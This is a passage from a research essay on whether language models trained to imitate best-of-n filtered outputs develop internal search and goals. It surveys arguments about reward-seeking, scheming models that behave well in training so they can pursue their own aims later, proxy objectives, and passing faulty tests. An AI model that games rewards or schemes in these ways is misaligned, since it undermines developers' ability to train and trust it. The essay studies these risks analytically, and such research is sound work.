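The closest case Vendrov discusses is AlphaZero's policy network. He expected it to do no search itself, but said he was confused about it. A commenter replied that it performs search more clearly than any other current system. They decided they were probably using "search" differently. Vendrov meant a system that behaves, especially in unfamiliar situations, as if it were iterating over solutions, and a large enough set of heuristics might do that. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a similar chess network, which counts against his original expectation. But that network's training data came from a tree search, which gives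 different information from a filter that picks the best of several finished answers.

The same commenter doubted that heuristics could explain human abilities, since people invented steam engines without breeding generations of them. Vendrov attributed more of human ability to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. He also cited AlphaStar, a program that he considered superhuman at the strategy game StarCraft and that very probably plays without evaluating many possibilities before each action. Neither example shows what a language model would learn from filtered answers.

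### Whether the criterion becomes a goal

Even if the student learns to search, it may not search for what the scorer rewards. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not usually produce an agent whose main goal is reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

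In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens rules such as grabbing trash when it appears near the centre of view. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its rules, it has no motive to seize the button, because its training strengthened rules about trash and not a desire for button presses.

Turner argues that although training selects agents that obtain high reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or the only red object in the room. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that pursue reproductive success as such.

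The essay originally made the stronger claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner withdrew this as a general statement in November 2022. He now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In 2023 he added that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly from reward, without planning.

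Filtered imitation starts out very close to reinforcement learning, as Qin and Springenberg's lower bound implies. A basic policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward, so imitating the outputs that pass a filter amounts to giving a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The two methods diverge later because imitation keeps training on the original samples, while reinforcement learning draws new ones.

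The comparison also helps explain why the original claim was too strong. The gradient changes whichever weights would make a kept token more probable, even if those weights did little to produce the token. If the answers came from a different model, the computations that produced them may not exist in the student.

Turner extends his lesson to loss signals, and a filtered student seems even less likely than his robot to value its score, since it never receives one. But his argument doesn't rule out internal search. He expects some trained agents to intelligently pursue aims such as putting trash away, and they might do so by searching. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes the target states an agent steers towards from the success metrics used to train it. The filter's criterion is a success metric. A student might search for correct proofs, or for proofs that look like those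 the scorer passed, without ever representing the score.

The case against Turner has grown since 2022. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer gwern disputed the claim for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of how reward-seeking could spread. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that use reasoning about how to get reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each approach becomes more common when it succeeds more often, and improves with use. Reasoning about reward may help in many environments, while a task-specific skill may help in only a few. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do, enough diversity in training makes it dominant, though it needs more environments if it is rarer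 at the start.

The model assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't improve the other, and nobody has checked it against real training. The essay warns against taking the details seriously. There is some evidence that language models do reason about reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes one that reasons at great length about what its environment is really for, especially when reward comes up. Its reasoning is so convoluted that it supports nearly any interpretation of the language model's motives.

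A filter could also make this kind of reasoning more common. Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's answers include written reasoning about what the scorer will accept, and 60 per cent of those pass, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. About 2 per cent of the kept answers will then contain such reasoning. But the filter can't keep reasoning that the base model never writes. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first.

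### Whether good imitators become planners

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be an obviously poor imitation, and better training should make such failures rarer. The argument's weak point is that no human has ever had the opportunity to take such control, so the training data contains no examples of what people would do with it.

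Cohen and Hutter allow that an imitator might plan internally. It may have to, to predict people who plan. But a planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails has no effect unless something sends the emails. The imitator would use the plan to predict what a person would write next, which wouldn't require carrying it out.

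Another argument concerns a hidden planner that imitates people during training to protect itself and pursues its own goal later. During training, the planner's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training would probably put the planner's weights to better use. This conclusion is less certain for networks in which the planner and the imitator share weights.

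Filtering weakens this reply because a search for outputs that satisfy the criterion would help the student predict which outputs survived, so training would favor keeping that search. The reply still counts against the student learning a planner with an unrelated goal.

Cohen and Hutter come closest to addressing the filtered case in their answer to David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that doing a task optimally may be a simpler concept than doing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn to do it optimally. They answer that the imitator has to account for its whole dataset, and that a rule that copies humans in most contexts but acts optimally in a few would be cumbersome. In the manuscript of the paper, they concede that this answer fails if every action in the dataset is optimal. They doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people can't generally recognise optimal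 actions. They add that no human has ever been optimal in the sense of taking over the world to ensure success.

A filter can partly build such a dataset, and when a program checks the answers, no human has to recognise the good ones. But best-of-16 only selects from what the base model wrote, so it can make any kind of answer at most 16 times as likely. A dangerous kind of answer with a base probability of one in a million rises to at most 16 in a million. One round therefore preserves much of the protection that imitation offers. After five rounds of filtering and exact imitation, the multiplier can exceed a million, so the limit no longer guarantees that such answers stay rare.

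Filtering also raises the level of ability the student imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disagrees, because language models imitate nearly all writers at once and can use fast search tools. Filtering gives the student another way to exceed the original writers, since a filter can select answers better than any they would usually have produced.

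Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that events unlikely under the demonstrator have a bounded probability under their imitator. But their imitator queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. If the demonstrator were a filtered model, the bound would cover only events that were unlikely after filtering.

Cohen's own work on reinforcement learning gives a further reason for caution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximises reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to an imitator of trusted humans. The imitator is an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In a new situation, it assigns some probability to the humans starting to behave differently,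 and more if the new behaviour is simple. Maximising reward is simple to describe, so the agent can do it while diverging only modestly from the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, once something unprecedented happens, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the lengths of a few programs, including one that computes the reward and one that recognises the event, plus a small constant for code that runs a search. It doesn't depend on how safely the humans being imitated behaved. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to the open model Mixtral-8x7B, it exploited the same weakness. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

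The theorem concerns optimization over an agent's whole lifetime, which is much stronger than a single filter. Choosing one answer from 16 supplies at most 4 bits of selection, probably far less than the programs in the theorem require. Stronger filters and repeated rounds reduce this difference. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term from their conclusion, because such agents learn to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. An ideal best-of-n student has the same output probabilities as a reinforcement-learning optimum, so their conclusion may not fully apply to a strongly filtered student. The risk also depends on whether the filter rewards later effects. A filter that checks a sum rewards only the answer, while the one used for the mental-health chatbot Ash rewarded replies likely to bring users back on later days.

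## The case that strong selection produces an internal search

A student that gives good answers to a huge variety of prompts might need many heuristics. A single procedure for finding good answers could take up less room in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019, and Wentworth extended it in 2022. Both wrote about trained networks in general, so applying their reasoning to filtered imitation takes extra steps.

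### Why a search can be shorter than the answers

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output a path through a maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a program that lists every turn is long, while a general program for solving mazes is fairly short. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it had trained on only one.

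The saving depends on the task having a structure common to its examples. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the same strategy of looking ahead and judging the results works in all of them. A network trained to reproduce random labels would gain nothing from a general method, because no rule connects the examples.

In filtered imitation, the list of turns corresponds to a large set of heuristics about which answers suit which questions. The maze solver corresponds to a program that proposes answers, applies a copy of the criterion to them and compares the results. A student that starts as a copy of the base model can already propose answers, so it would only need to add the criterion and the comparison, neither of which has to grow with the number of prompts.

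### When a search is worth learning

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show how variety could favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Learning a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of the total. The rest goes into tuning heuristics and has to be divided among the N situations, so each situation gets

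(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. For example, let P be 10,000, and suppose that a search able to pick the best of 16 options, which is worth 4 bits, costs 2,000 bits to learn. With 100 kinds of situation, heuristics alone supply 100 bits each, and learning the search reduces the total to 84. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics alone supply 10 bits, and the search raises the total to 12. The break-even point is f(x)/x, or 500 kinds.

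The model rests on what its inventors call questionable simplifying assumptions. The least realistic one for language models is that different situations have nothing in common. For example, the same few rules solve many algebra problems, so N may be far smaller than the number of prompts.

Hubinger and colleagues also concede that heuristics had the advantage in many models of the time. Developers spent far more computation on training these models than on running them, which made it efficient to do most of the optimization during training. Models that write long chains of thought now use much more computation per answer. This weakens the concession, although the extra computation passes through written text.

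The table lists the main conditions they discuss and how each might apply to a filtered student.

| Condition | Effect on the odds of internal search | In filtered imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Raises them, because a search can adapt to each new case | Depends on the range of prompts |
| Simple rules that solve the task perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe | Lowers them | Likely for criteria such as length or format |
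| Training that favours short programs | Raises them | Disputed |
| A penalty on running time | Lowers them, because ready-made heuristics are faster | A fixed number of layers has a similar effect |
| Ability to store intermediate results | Raises them, because the network has longer to compute | Written reasoning provides this |
| Training by small improvements | Lowers them if a half-built search is useless | Applies to all gradient descent |
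| A search built into the system by its designers | Lowers them, because the network has less left to do | Applies if developers still run best-of-n on the student's answers |
| A need to predict people | Raises them, because people plan and the network could reuse the same machinery | Applies to base models trained on human writing |

The last condition could matter a lot. If the base model had already learned a search routine from predicting people who plan, fine-tuning would only have to direct that routine at the filter's criterion. Then f(x) would be much lower than if fine-tuning had to build a search from nothing, and a few thousand filtered answers might be enough.

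### A search routine that works for many goals

Efficient search needs heuristics, which tend to be specialised, and a general search routine would save little space if every new goal needed its own set. Wentworth replies that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because many problems in the same environment share constraints such as limited time and money. For example, someone with little free time does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Similarly, straight-line distance is a useful guide for road trips between most pairs of cities.

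A planner can also produce heuristics with general methods such as *problem relaxation*, in which it ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path from any position to the exit is a straight line. The length of that line roughly indicates how promising the position is, so a search can explore the closer positions first.

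Wentworth adds that large problems often break into smaller ones of the same kind. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle also looks for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, and it can use the same routine for each by changing the destination. A compact network would therefore do better to store one routine that accepts any destination than a separate routine for each.

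Training a student on one fixed criterion could still favour a routine that accepts many goals, because each step towards meeting that criterion has its own intermediate goal. A student trained on mathematics may only ever need correct final answers, but to reach them it has to find a useful substitution, then a way to factor an expression, and so on.

Wentworth does not expect the network to generate complete plans and discard the bad ones, a method he calls "babble and prune". A plan with 20 decisions and 10 options for each has 10^20 complete versions. If the decisions fall into ten independent pairs, a planner can check 100 combinations for each pair, or 1,000 in total. One commenter objected that solving the smaller problems still seems to involve generating options and checking them. Wentworth replied that this is fine once a problem has only a few dimensions, because breaking up the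 large problem is most of the work. A student that worked this way would still be doing internal search as defined here if it compared options at some stage.

Vendrov, who had objected that search wastes a fixed computing budget, commented that Wentworth's essay had made him think inner algorithms like A* were substantially more likely. But he thought that reusing a routine on subproblems would favour search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, has different weights in each layer, so it would need several copies of the routine within a single forward pass, which removes much of the benefit of reuse. When it writes out its reasoning, however, it can reuse the whole network for every token.

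### What stronger filtering changes

Increasing n gives the student more selection to reproduce, but each doubling adds at most one bit, so best-of-16 supplies up to 4 bits and best-of-1,024 up to 10. Imitating the filter can reduce an ideal student's loss by at most 1.84 nats per answer at n = 16 and 5.93 at n = 1,024. Heuristics can probably supply the first few bits by ruling out plainly bad answers. Picking out the best answer in a thousand may require working out where each choice leads in that particular problem, which would favour search. This depends on the criterion, since a filter that keeps the shortest answer is as easy to describe for 1,024 answers as for 16.

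More varied prompts make stored answers less useful. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, pointed out that a system can't rely on memorised responses if it keeps encountering new situations, and that developers already discourage memorisation by not repeating training examples.

Experiments on small transformers support part of this reasoning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences drawn from a fixed set of tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own mixture of balls, and the network predicted the next ball from those already drawn. Networks trained on few urns learned to recognise which urn the balls came from, while those trained on many learned to estimate the mixture directly from the balls, which also works for new urns. The same shift occurred on regression and classification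 tasks. A formula based on a tradeoff between each strategy's accuracy and complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

Variety can therefore push a network from memorising towards a general procedure, but that procedure need not be a search. To estimate the mixture, the network only has to count balls and make a small correction, without comparing candidates. The training data were also unfiltered.

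Brevity may not be the only reason networks learn general procedures instead of memorising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They attribute the switch from memorising to generalising to which circuit develops first during training. Above a certain number of chains, the general circuit developed first, and the training time it needed did not depend on the number of chains. For some range above that threshold, the network generalised at first and later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues suggest that with still more chains it would generalise indefinitely, because it can't encode them all. If students trained on filtered answers behave similarly, many passes over the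 same few thousand answers could replace a general method with memorised answers.

Repeated rounds of filtering might make it easier for the student to develop an internal search through small improvements. A weak ability to compare options would help some answers pass the filter, and the next round would train the student on those answers. But repeated rounds also concentrate probability on a few top answers to each prompt. If developers reuse prompts, the student can increasingly succeed by memorising one answer for each. Using new prompts in each round would prevent this.

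The case for search is strongest when the criterion is simple to state but hard to satisfy. Suppose each prompt lists 20 numbers and asks for a selection that adds up to exactly 1,000. Checking an answer takes a single sum, but there are more than a million possible selections. Solutions to old lists don't help with new ones, and heuristics such as starting with the largest number will often fail. A student network that compared several ways of making up the rest of the total would have a clear advantage. Some of the unfiltered outputs must also be correct, so that the student has solutions to imitate.

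### How the search could pursue a proxy

A student that learned to search might not search for what the filter rewards. Suppose a scorer rates delivery routes by travel time, and developers train a student on the fastest of 16 routes for each prompt. If traffic on every road in the training towns moves at 30 km/h, the shortest route is always the fastest. Selecting routes by distance would then produce exactly the same training data as selecting them by time, and more data from these towns would not help determine which criterion the scorer used.

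In a new town, traffic on the 15 km route moves at 90 km/h, so the journey takes 10 minutes. A student that searches for the shortest time will choose this route, while one that searches for the shortest distance will search as well as before but choose the 10 km route, which still takes 20 minutes.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so any proxy that ranks the base model's outputs in the same order as the true criterion on every training prompt would produce the same data. A quantilizer allows even more proxies, because a proxy need only agree with the true criterion on which outputs pass.

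Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxies. A student that minimises distance doesn't need to represent traffic speeds, so a preference for short programs could favour the proxy as well as the search. Proxies can also save computation. Disliking pain tends to help humans survive and reproduce. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Limits on computation could therefore make a search less likely to form, but more likely to use an easily computed proxy if it does.

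Some training signals contain enough information to identify the true objective without selecting for it. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward isn't for pressing the button. But a network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so training doesn't favour either. A student trained on filtered outputs has even less information, because it never receives a reward.

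### From a short criterion to a student that computes with it

If the selection criterion has a short description, a short program could search for outputs that meet it. The student will learn that program only if training favours short programs and can find this one. The first condition is disputed, and the second is a question of learnability.

Wentworth relies on the argument that simple solutions correspond to more settings of the weights, because they leave more parameters free to vary. Vendrov answered that if this were true, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops sharply after a factor of about 2. He attributed good generalization to *weight decay*, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training to keep their norm, or overall size, small. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that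 a solution that leaves half the directions in weight space free already corresponds to a very large number of weight settings. He added that those directions may not match individual parameters that a developer could delete. He suspected that a small norm and a short description amount to roughly the same thing.

Vendrov said such an equivalence would be decisive for him, and Musat (2026) has since proved a version of it in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with unlimited memory and fixed-precision weights. For a function whose shortest program is K bits long, the smallest possible norm, suitably scaled and raised to a fixed power, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. In the proof, the pattern of zero and non-zero weights stores the program, and the network reads it out and runs it. A long running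 time doesn't increase the norm, so a short but slow search program would count as simple.

The theorem describes the best possible network and doesn't show that training finds it. It also gives little support to the argument about free parameters. Musat considered very large looped networks with independent random weights and found that either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never produce output.

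In networks without loops, a small norm seems to favour small circuits, meaning those with few logical operations in total, rather than short programs. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, as in a transformer. He proved that, for functions that are hard enough to approximate, a small value of a certain weighted norm roughly corresponds to a small circuit. Minimising this norm guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one's size. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a program's running time far exceeds its length.

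Exhaustive search is a program of that kind. It can try every subset of 20 numbers in a few lines of code, because a loop reuses the same instructions about a million times. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate components for each subset. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A language model resembles a circuit while it computes a single token and a looped program while it writes a long answer. If these results carry over to real training, a preference for small norms would favour search in written reasoning more than search within a forward pass.

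Some evidence from fine-tuning suggests that training can favour a general solution over a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines language models that behave badly in many unrelated settings after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area. The models could learn to behave badly in that area alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. A post on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the general solution also reached a lower training loss, even after accounting for its norm. When the researchers removed a penalty that had kept the bad behaviour narrow and continued training, the model returned to the general solution. A filtered student might similarly adopt a general aim that the base model already represents, such as writing answers that would pass a test. But the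 general solution was a broad tendency, and nothing in the results indicates that the models searched internally.

Other evidence suggests that direct training often fails to exploit a simple criterion. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model on people's preferences and then using it for reinforcement learning gives better results than training the language model on those preferences directly. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, the two approaches should give equally good models. They then tested several explanations on text summarisation and found most support for one that applies when judging an answer is simpler than producing it. On such problems, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging answers, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while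 direct training searches a much larger set.

If direct training had already led the language model to learn the simple rule and search for outputs that satisfy it, a separate reward model should have added little. The directly trained models also saw rejected answers alongside preferred ones, an advantage that a filtered student lacks. The comparison measured only performance, so it doesn't rule out a weak or partial search inside these models. But it is evidence against assuming that a student will use a rule internally just because the rule is simple.

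## The case for a mixture, and where the three views part

A commenter on Vendrov's essay asked whether a network has to be either "pure search" or "no search". The commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. He added that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option, and so would be a form of control.

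On this third view, one network can contain heuristics, brief comparisons of a few options, and goals that are active only in certain contexts. The useful questions about a student are then how much it searches, what it searches over, and when.

### How much search, and over what

*Searching for Search* suggests asking where a process's bits of optimization come from. Suppose only one in about a million possible next steps in a proof works, so finding it takes 20 bits. If the student's heuristics narrow these to eight and it then compares the eight, the heuristics supply 17 bits and the comparison supplies 3. This student does internal search, but giving it a new criterion would change little, because it could still choose only among the eight steps its heuristics proposed.

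People may be similar. Vendrov thinks a person working on a hard problem directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and relies on abstractions and analogies for the rest. He would call this "not very search-like", but Wentworth's broader definition of search includes it.

Familiar search algorithms may also be a poor guide to what a network searches over. A* and the tree searches in game programs generate possible solutions, score them and refine the promising ones. *Searching for Search* gives two reasons why a learned search might look different.

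The first is compression. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do, because they treat common groups of pieces as single units. This advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network could likewise search over a small set of learned concepts in which good solutions are relatively common, so it has fewer candidates to consider. Compression also removes some of the regularities that would help a researcher recognise those candidates in the network's activations.

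The second is that a network could search over constraints. A chess player, for example, can start by searching through the opponent's threats instead of possible moves, since any successful plan has to deal with those threats. Transformers seem to form a draft answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones, so a network might find a constraint that the draft breaks and then use that constraint to improve the draft.

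The goal of a learned search could be just as hard to find. In A*, a programmer can point to the destination in the code and change it. Nobody knows what the corresponding part of a learned search would look like, or how it would affect the rest of the computation. All of this is conjecture about what networks could do, and the essay also allows that transformers might use only a giant collection of heuristics.

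### Heuristics as the parts of a search

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) uses "heuristic" more broadly, for any small, simple function that a network learns, such as a lookup or a logical rule that strengthens one feature when two others are present. The essay proposes that networks consist of many such functions, and that later layers use the results of earlier ones. Such a network could still search or plan by combining these functions. "If option A scores higher than option B, choose A" is a simple rule, so heuristics in this sense are not an alternative to search.

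The essay concedes that some versions of this hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough collection of simple functions can reproduce any computation. A more testable version is that people will be able to understand the functions and how they combine. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who made a more specific forecast about systems trained by reinforcement learning. He expected their heuristics to become more general as the systems became more powerful, but not to separate naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a search.

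Carlsmith (2023) describes a similar contrast in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. A system with "clean" goal-directedness keeps its goal separate from its general machinery for achieving goals, so changing the goal redirects the machinery. In a "messy" system, goals, beliefs, skills and habits are tangled together. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but can also walk past a jar of cookies and take one without having decided to.

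Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, and a narrow range of environments that demands speed to favour local rules. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets. Real systems have limited computing power and train on a limited range of situations, so he thinks even somewhat superhuman systems will probably stay messy to some extent.

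If a student is messy, training cannot simply give it a new goal. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate the wages and someone who enjoys the work for its own sake. The advocate will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects how he handles the animals. Similarly, fine-tuning a messy student on filtered answers would have to adjust many separate habits. This weakens the suggestion that the student could take a search routine from the base model and redirect it towards the filter's criterion. But Carlsmith's evidence is mostly analogies with people, and networks may be organised differently.

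### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of how training could produce different aims, or mixtures of them. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects its actions. A pattern's influence is roughly how much removing it would change the AI's action probabilities across many contexts. A pattern gains influence when training selects the behaviour it causes.

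In the main example, developers use reinforcement learning to train a coding agent, and its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could each earn the maximum reward.

| Kind of motivation | What the agent pursues | Why it earns high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Selection itself, or a close cause of it such as reward | High reward is the aim, or leads directly to it |
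| Scheming | Something that selection makes possible, such as a long-term goal that requires power | The agent needs to keep its influence after training |
| A patchwork, or "kludge" | Several narrow things, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model | With the right weights, the narrow aims add up to maximum reward |

If some of the tests contain errors, passing those tests requires wrong code, so an agent that only wants to write correct code would score slightly lower. The motivation the developers intended may therefore be at a disadvantage.

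All three kinds can produce the same behaviour in training, so other influences must determine which one develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors, by analogy with Bayesian inference, in which a final probability depends on both a starting probability and the evidence. One is what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never happened to try them.

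The other priors favour different outcomes. A single general aim might need fewer parameters than many narrow ones. Narrow rules are faster, because the AI can skip working out how an action serves a distant goal. Scheming could be likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it, though one commenter objected that counting goals is not a valid argument without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign weights to these influences, so their model organises the possible outcomes but doesn't predict which will occur.

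They do give a reason why varied training should work against a patchwork of narrow motives. Suppose the AI enters a new environment for which it has no suitable narrow motive, but it can work out which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever general aim led it to take those actions. For example, if each environment strengthens a narrow motive by 10 units in that environment alone, and a general aim by 1 unit everywhere, then after 50 environments the general aim has gained 50 units and each narrow motive only 10.

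The argument depends on the gains carrying over between environments, which is also a central assumption in *Physics of RL*. A commenter there pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, without being a form of reward-seeking. Variety may therefore strengthen general skills more than general aims. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising it. Another commenter replied that language models do memorise some of their training text, and that larger ones may memorise more.

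A patchwork of motives might suffice if the incentives in training are not very diverse. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, such as one fixed reward model and some sets of tests, and the AI could then have one motive for each. For a student trained on filtered outputs, the number of different filtering criteria therefore matters as well as the number of prompts. Ten thousand varied mathematics problems might favour a general way of solving them. But if one program checks them all, they contain only one incentive, so training on them does little to favour a general aim of satisfying whatever scorer is in use.

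Mallen and Shlegeris write about reinforcement learning and treat imitation mainly as a source of priors. In a single round of filtered imitation, the student produces no answers during training, so its own behaviour cannot be rewarded. Training strengthens patterns that make the kept answers more probable, so it could strengthen a computation that predicts what the scorer accepts, even if that computation has no aim of being selected. Their model applies more directly to repeated rounds, in which the filter judges the student's own answers. One round of best-of-16 is also fairly weak selection, so a student trained for only one round should keep most of the base model's habits.

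The model doesn't specify a mechanism inside the network. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to describe the AI's behaviour in a way that helps predict its decisions, and they don't claim that any part of the network corresponds to it. Their definition even covers the tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one. So a student that behaves like a reward-seeker may not be doing any internal search.

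*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes depend on how researchers interpret a network's internal states. It is also hard to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. This is a serious difficulty for naming a student's goal, but less of a problem for finding out whether the student compares candidates, which researchers can investigate without agreeing on what counts as a goal.

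### Four questions on which the views differ

**Is the criterion represented inside the student?** All three views allow the student to represent features that go with high scores. They differ on whether the student has one general measure of quality or many separate cues. A student trained on mathematics might have learned one way to estimate whether any solution is likely to be correct, or it might have learned separate signs for algebra and geometry.

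The three views differ mainly over whether a search can run in the steps available in a forward pass, and less over whether it can run in written reasoning. The answer depends partly on what the student searches over, since comparing three constraints takes far less computation than comparing three complete proofs.

**Does training favour search over heuristics?** Even if a network is able to run a search, training may never produce one. The three views differ on whether training favours short programs, how much computation a search requires, and how varied the prompts must be before heuristics stop being enough.

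**Does the search govern behaviour outside the training distribution?** A student could contain a working search that rarely affects its answers. It might compare options in number puzzles but rely on habit when giving medical advice. Much of the safety concern depends on this question.

| Question | Shortcuts | Internal search | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion represented? | Only as scattered cues that go with high scores | Yes, as the criterion or a compact proxy that the student uses across many prompts | In part, with a general measure for some kinds of prompt and separate cues for others |
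| Can a search run in the steps available? | Barely in a forward pass, but more easily in written reasoning | Yes, especially if it breaks the problem into smaller ones | Yes, but within a forward pass it covers only a few options or a few steps ahead |
| Does training prefer it to heuristics? | Usually not, except in tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes | Yes, if prompts are varied and the criterion is simple to state but hard to satisfy | Only where heuristics work badly, and the search still relies on them to propose options |
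| Does it govern behaviour outside the training distribution? | No. Answers stay close to familiar patterns or become unreliable | Yes. The student keeps finding outputs that score well on its own objective | In some contexts. Elsewhere, habits decide |

The answers partly depend on one another. If a search cannot run within a forward pass, training cannot produce one there, whatever kind of solution it favours. But finding the criterion inside the student would not answer the other three questions.

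The mixture view is the easiest to reconcile with any result after the fact, so its supporters need to say in advance where they expect to find search. Suppose developers train one student on two sets of filtered answers, one of polite replies to customers and the other of numbers picked from a list to add up to a target. A supporter could predict that the student will compare candidates when it picks numbers but not when it writes to customers. If the student compared candidates on both tasks, or on neither, that prediction would be wrong.

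## Whether a network can carry out a search, and whether training finds it

### What fits into one forward pass

A transformer updates its activations at every token position at once, layer by layer, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. A network with 80 layers can do many calculations in parallel. But when each calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many the network can do in a single pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed. To continue the sequence of calculations, the network has to generate a token and start a new pass with that token as input.

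A student can't run best-of-n internally because it can't do enough sequential computation before it writes its first token. Generating 16 answers of 300 tokens each takes 4,800 forward passes. The answers are independent, so a wide enough network might work on all 16 in parallel. But each token in an answer depends on the tokens before it, so the original model needed 300 passes in a row to write each one. The student has no such series of passes before its first token, so at most it could form rough outlines of a few answers.

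Comparing candidates side by side also uses up weights. Each layer applies its weights once at each position, so if ten candidates exist only as activations at one position, the network needs ten copies of the circuit that evaluates a candidate. One copy is enough when the candidates appear in the text, because every position uses the same weights.

A student network could more easily do a small internal search, comparing a few possible next steps. For example, partway through solving an equation, it might estimate how likely factoring and substituting are each to lead to an answer that passes the filter, then give the better one more probability.

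The network could also skip the comparison and learn how much each token changes the continuation value as a direct function of the text so far. Every language model already ends its forward pass by scoring each token in its vocabulary, so it could produce the estimates for all tokens in one step. This scoring involves internal search if the network works out something about what would follow particular tokens and the scores depend on the result, but heuristics can also produce the scores without search.

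### Looking several steps ahead

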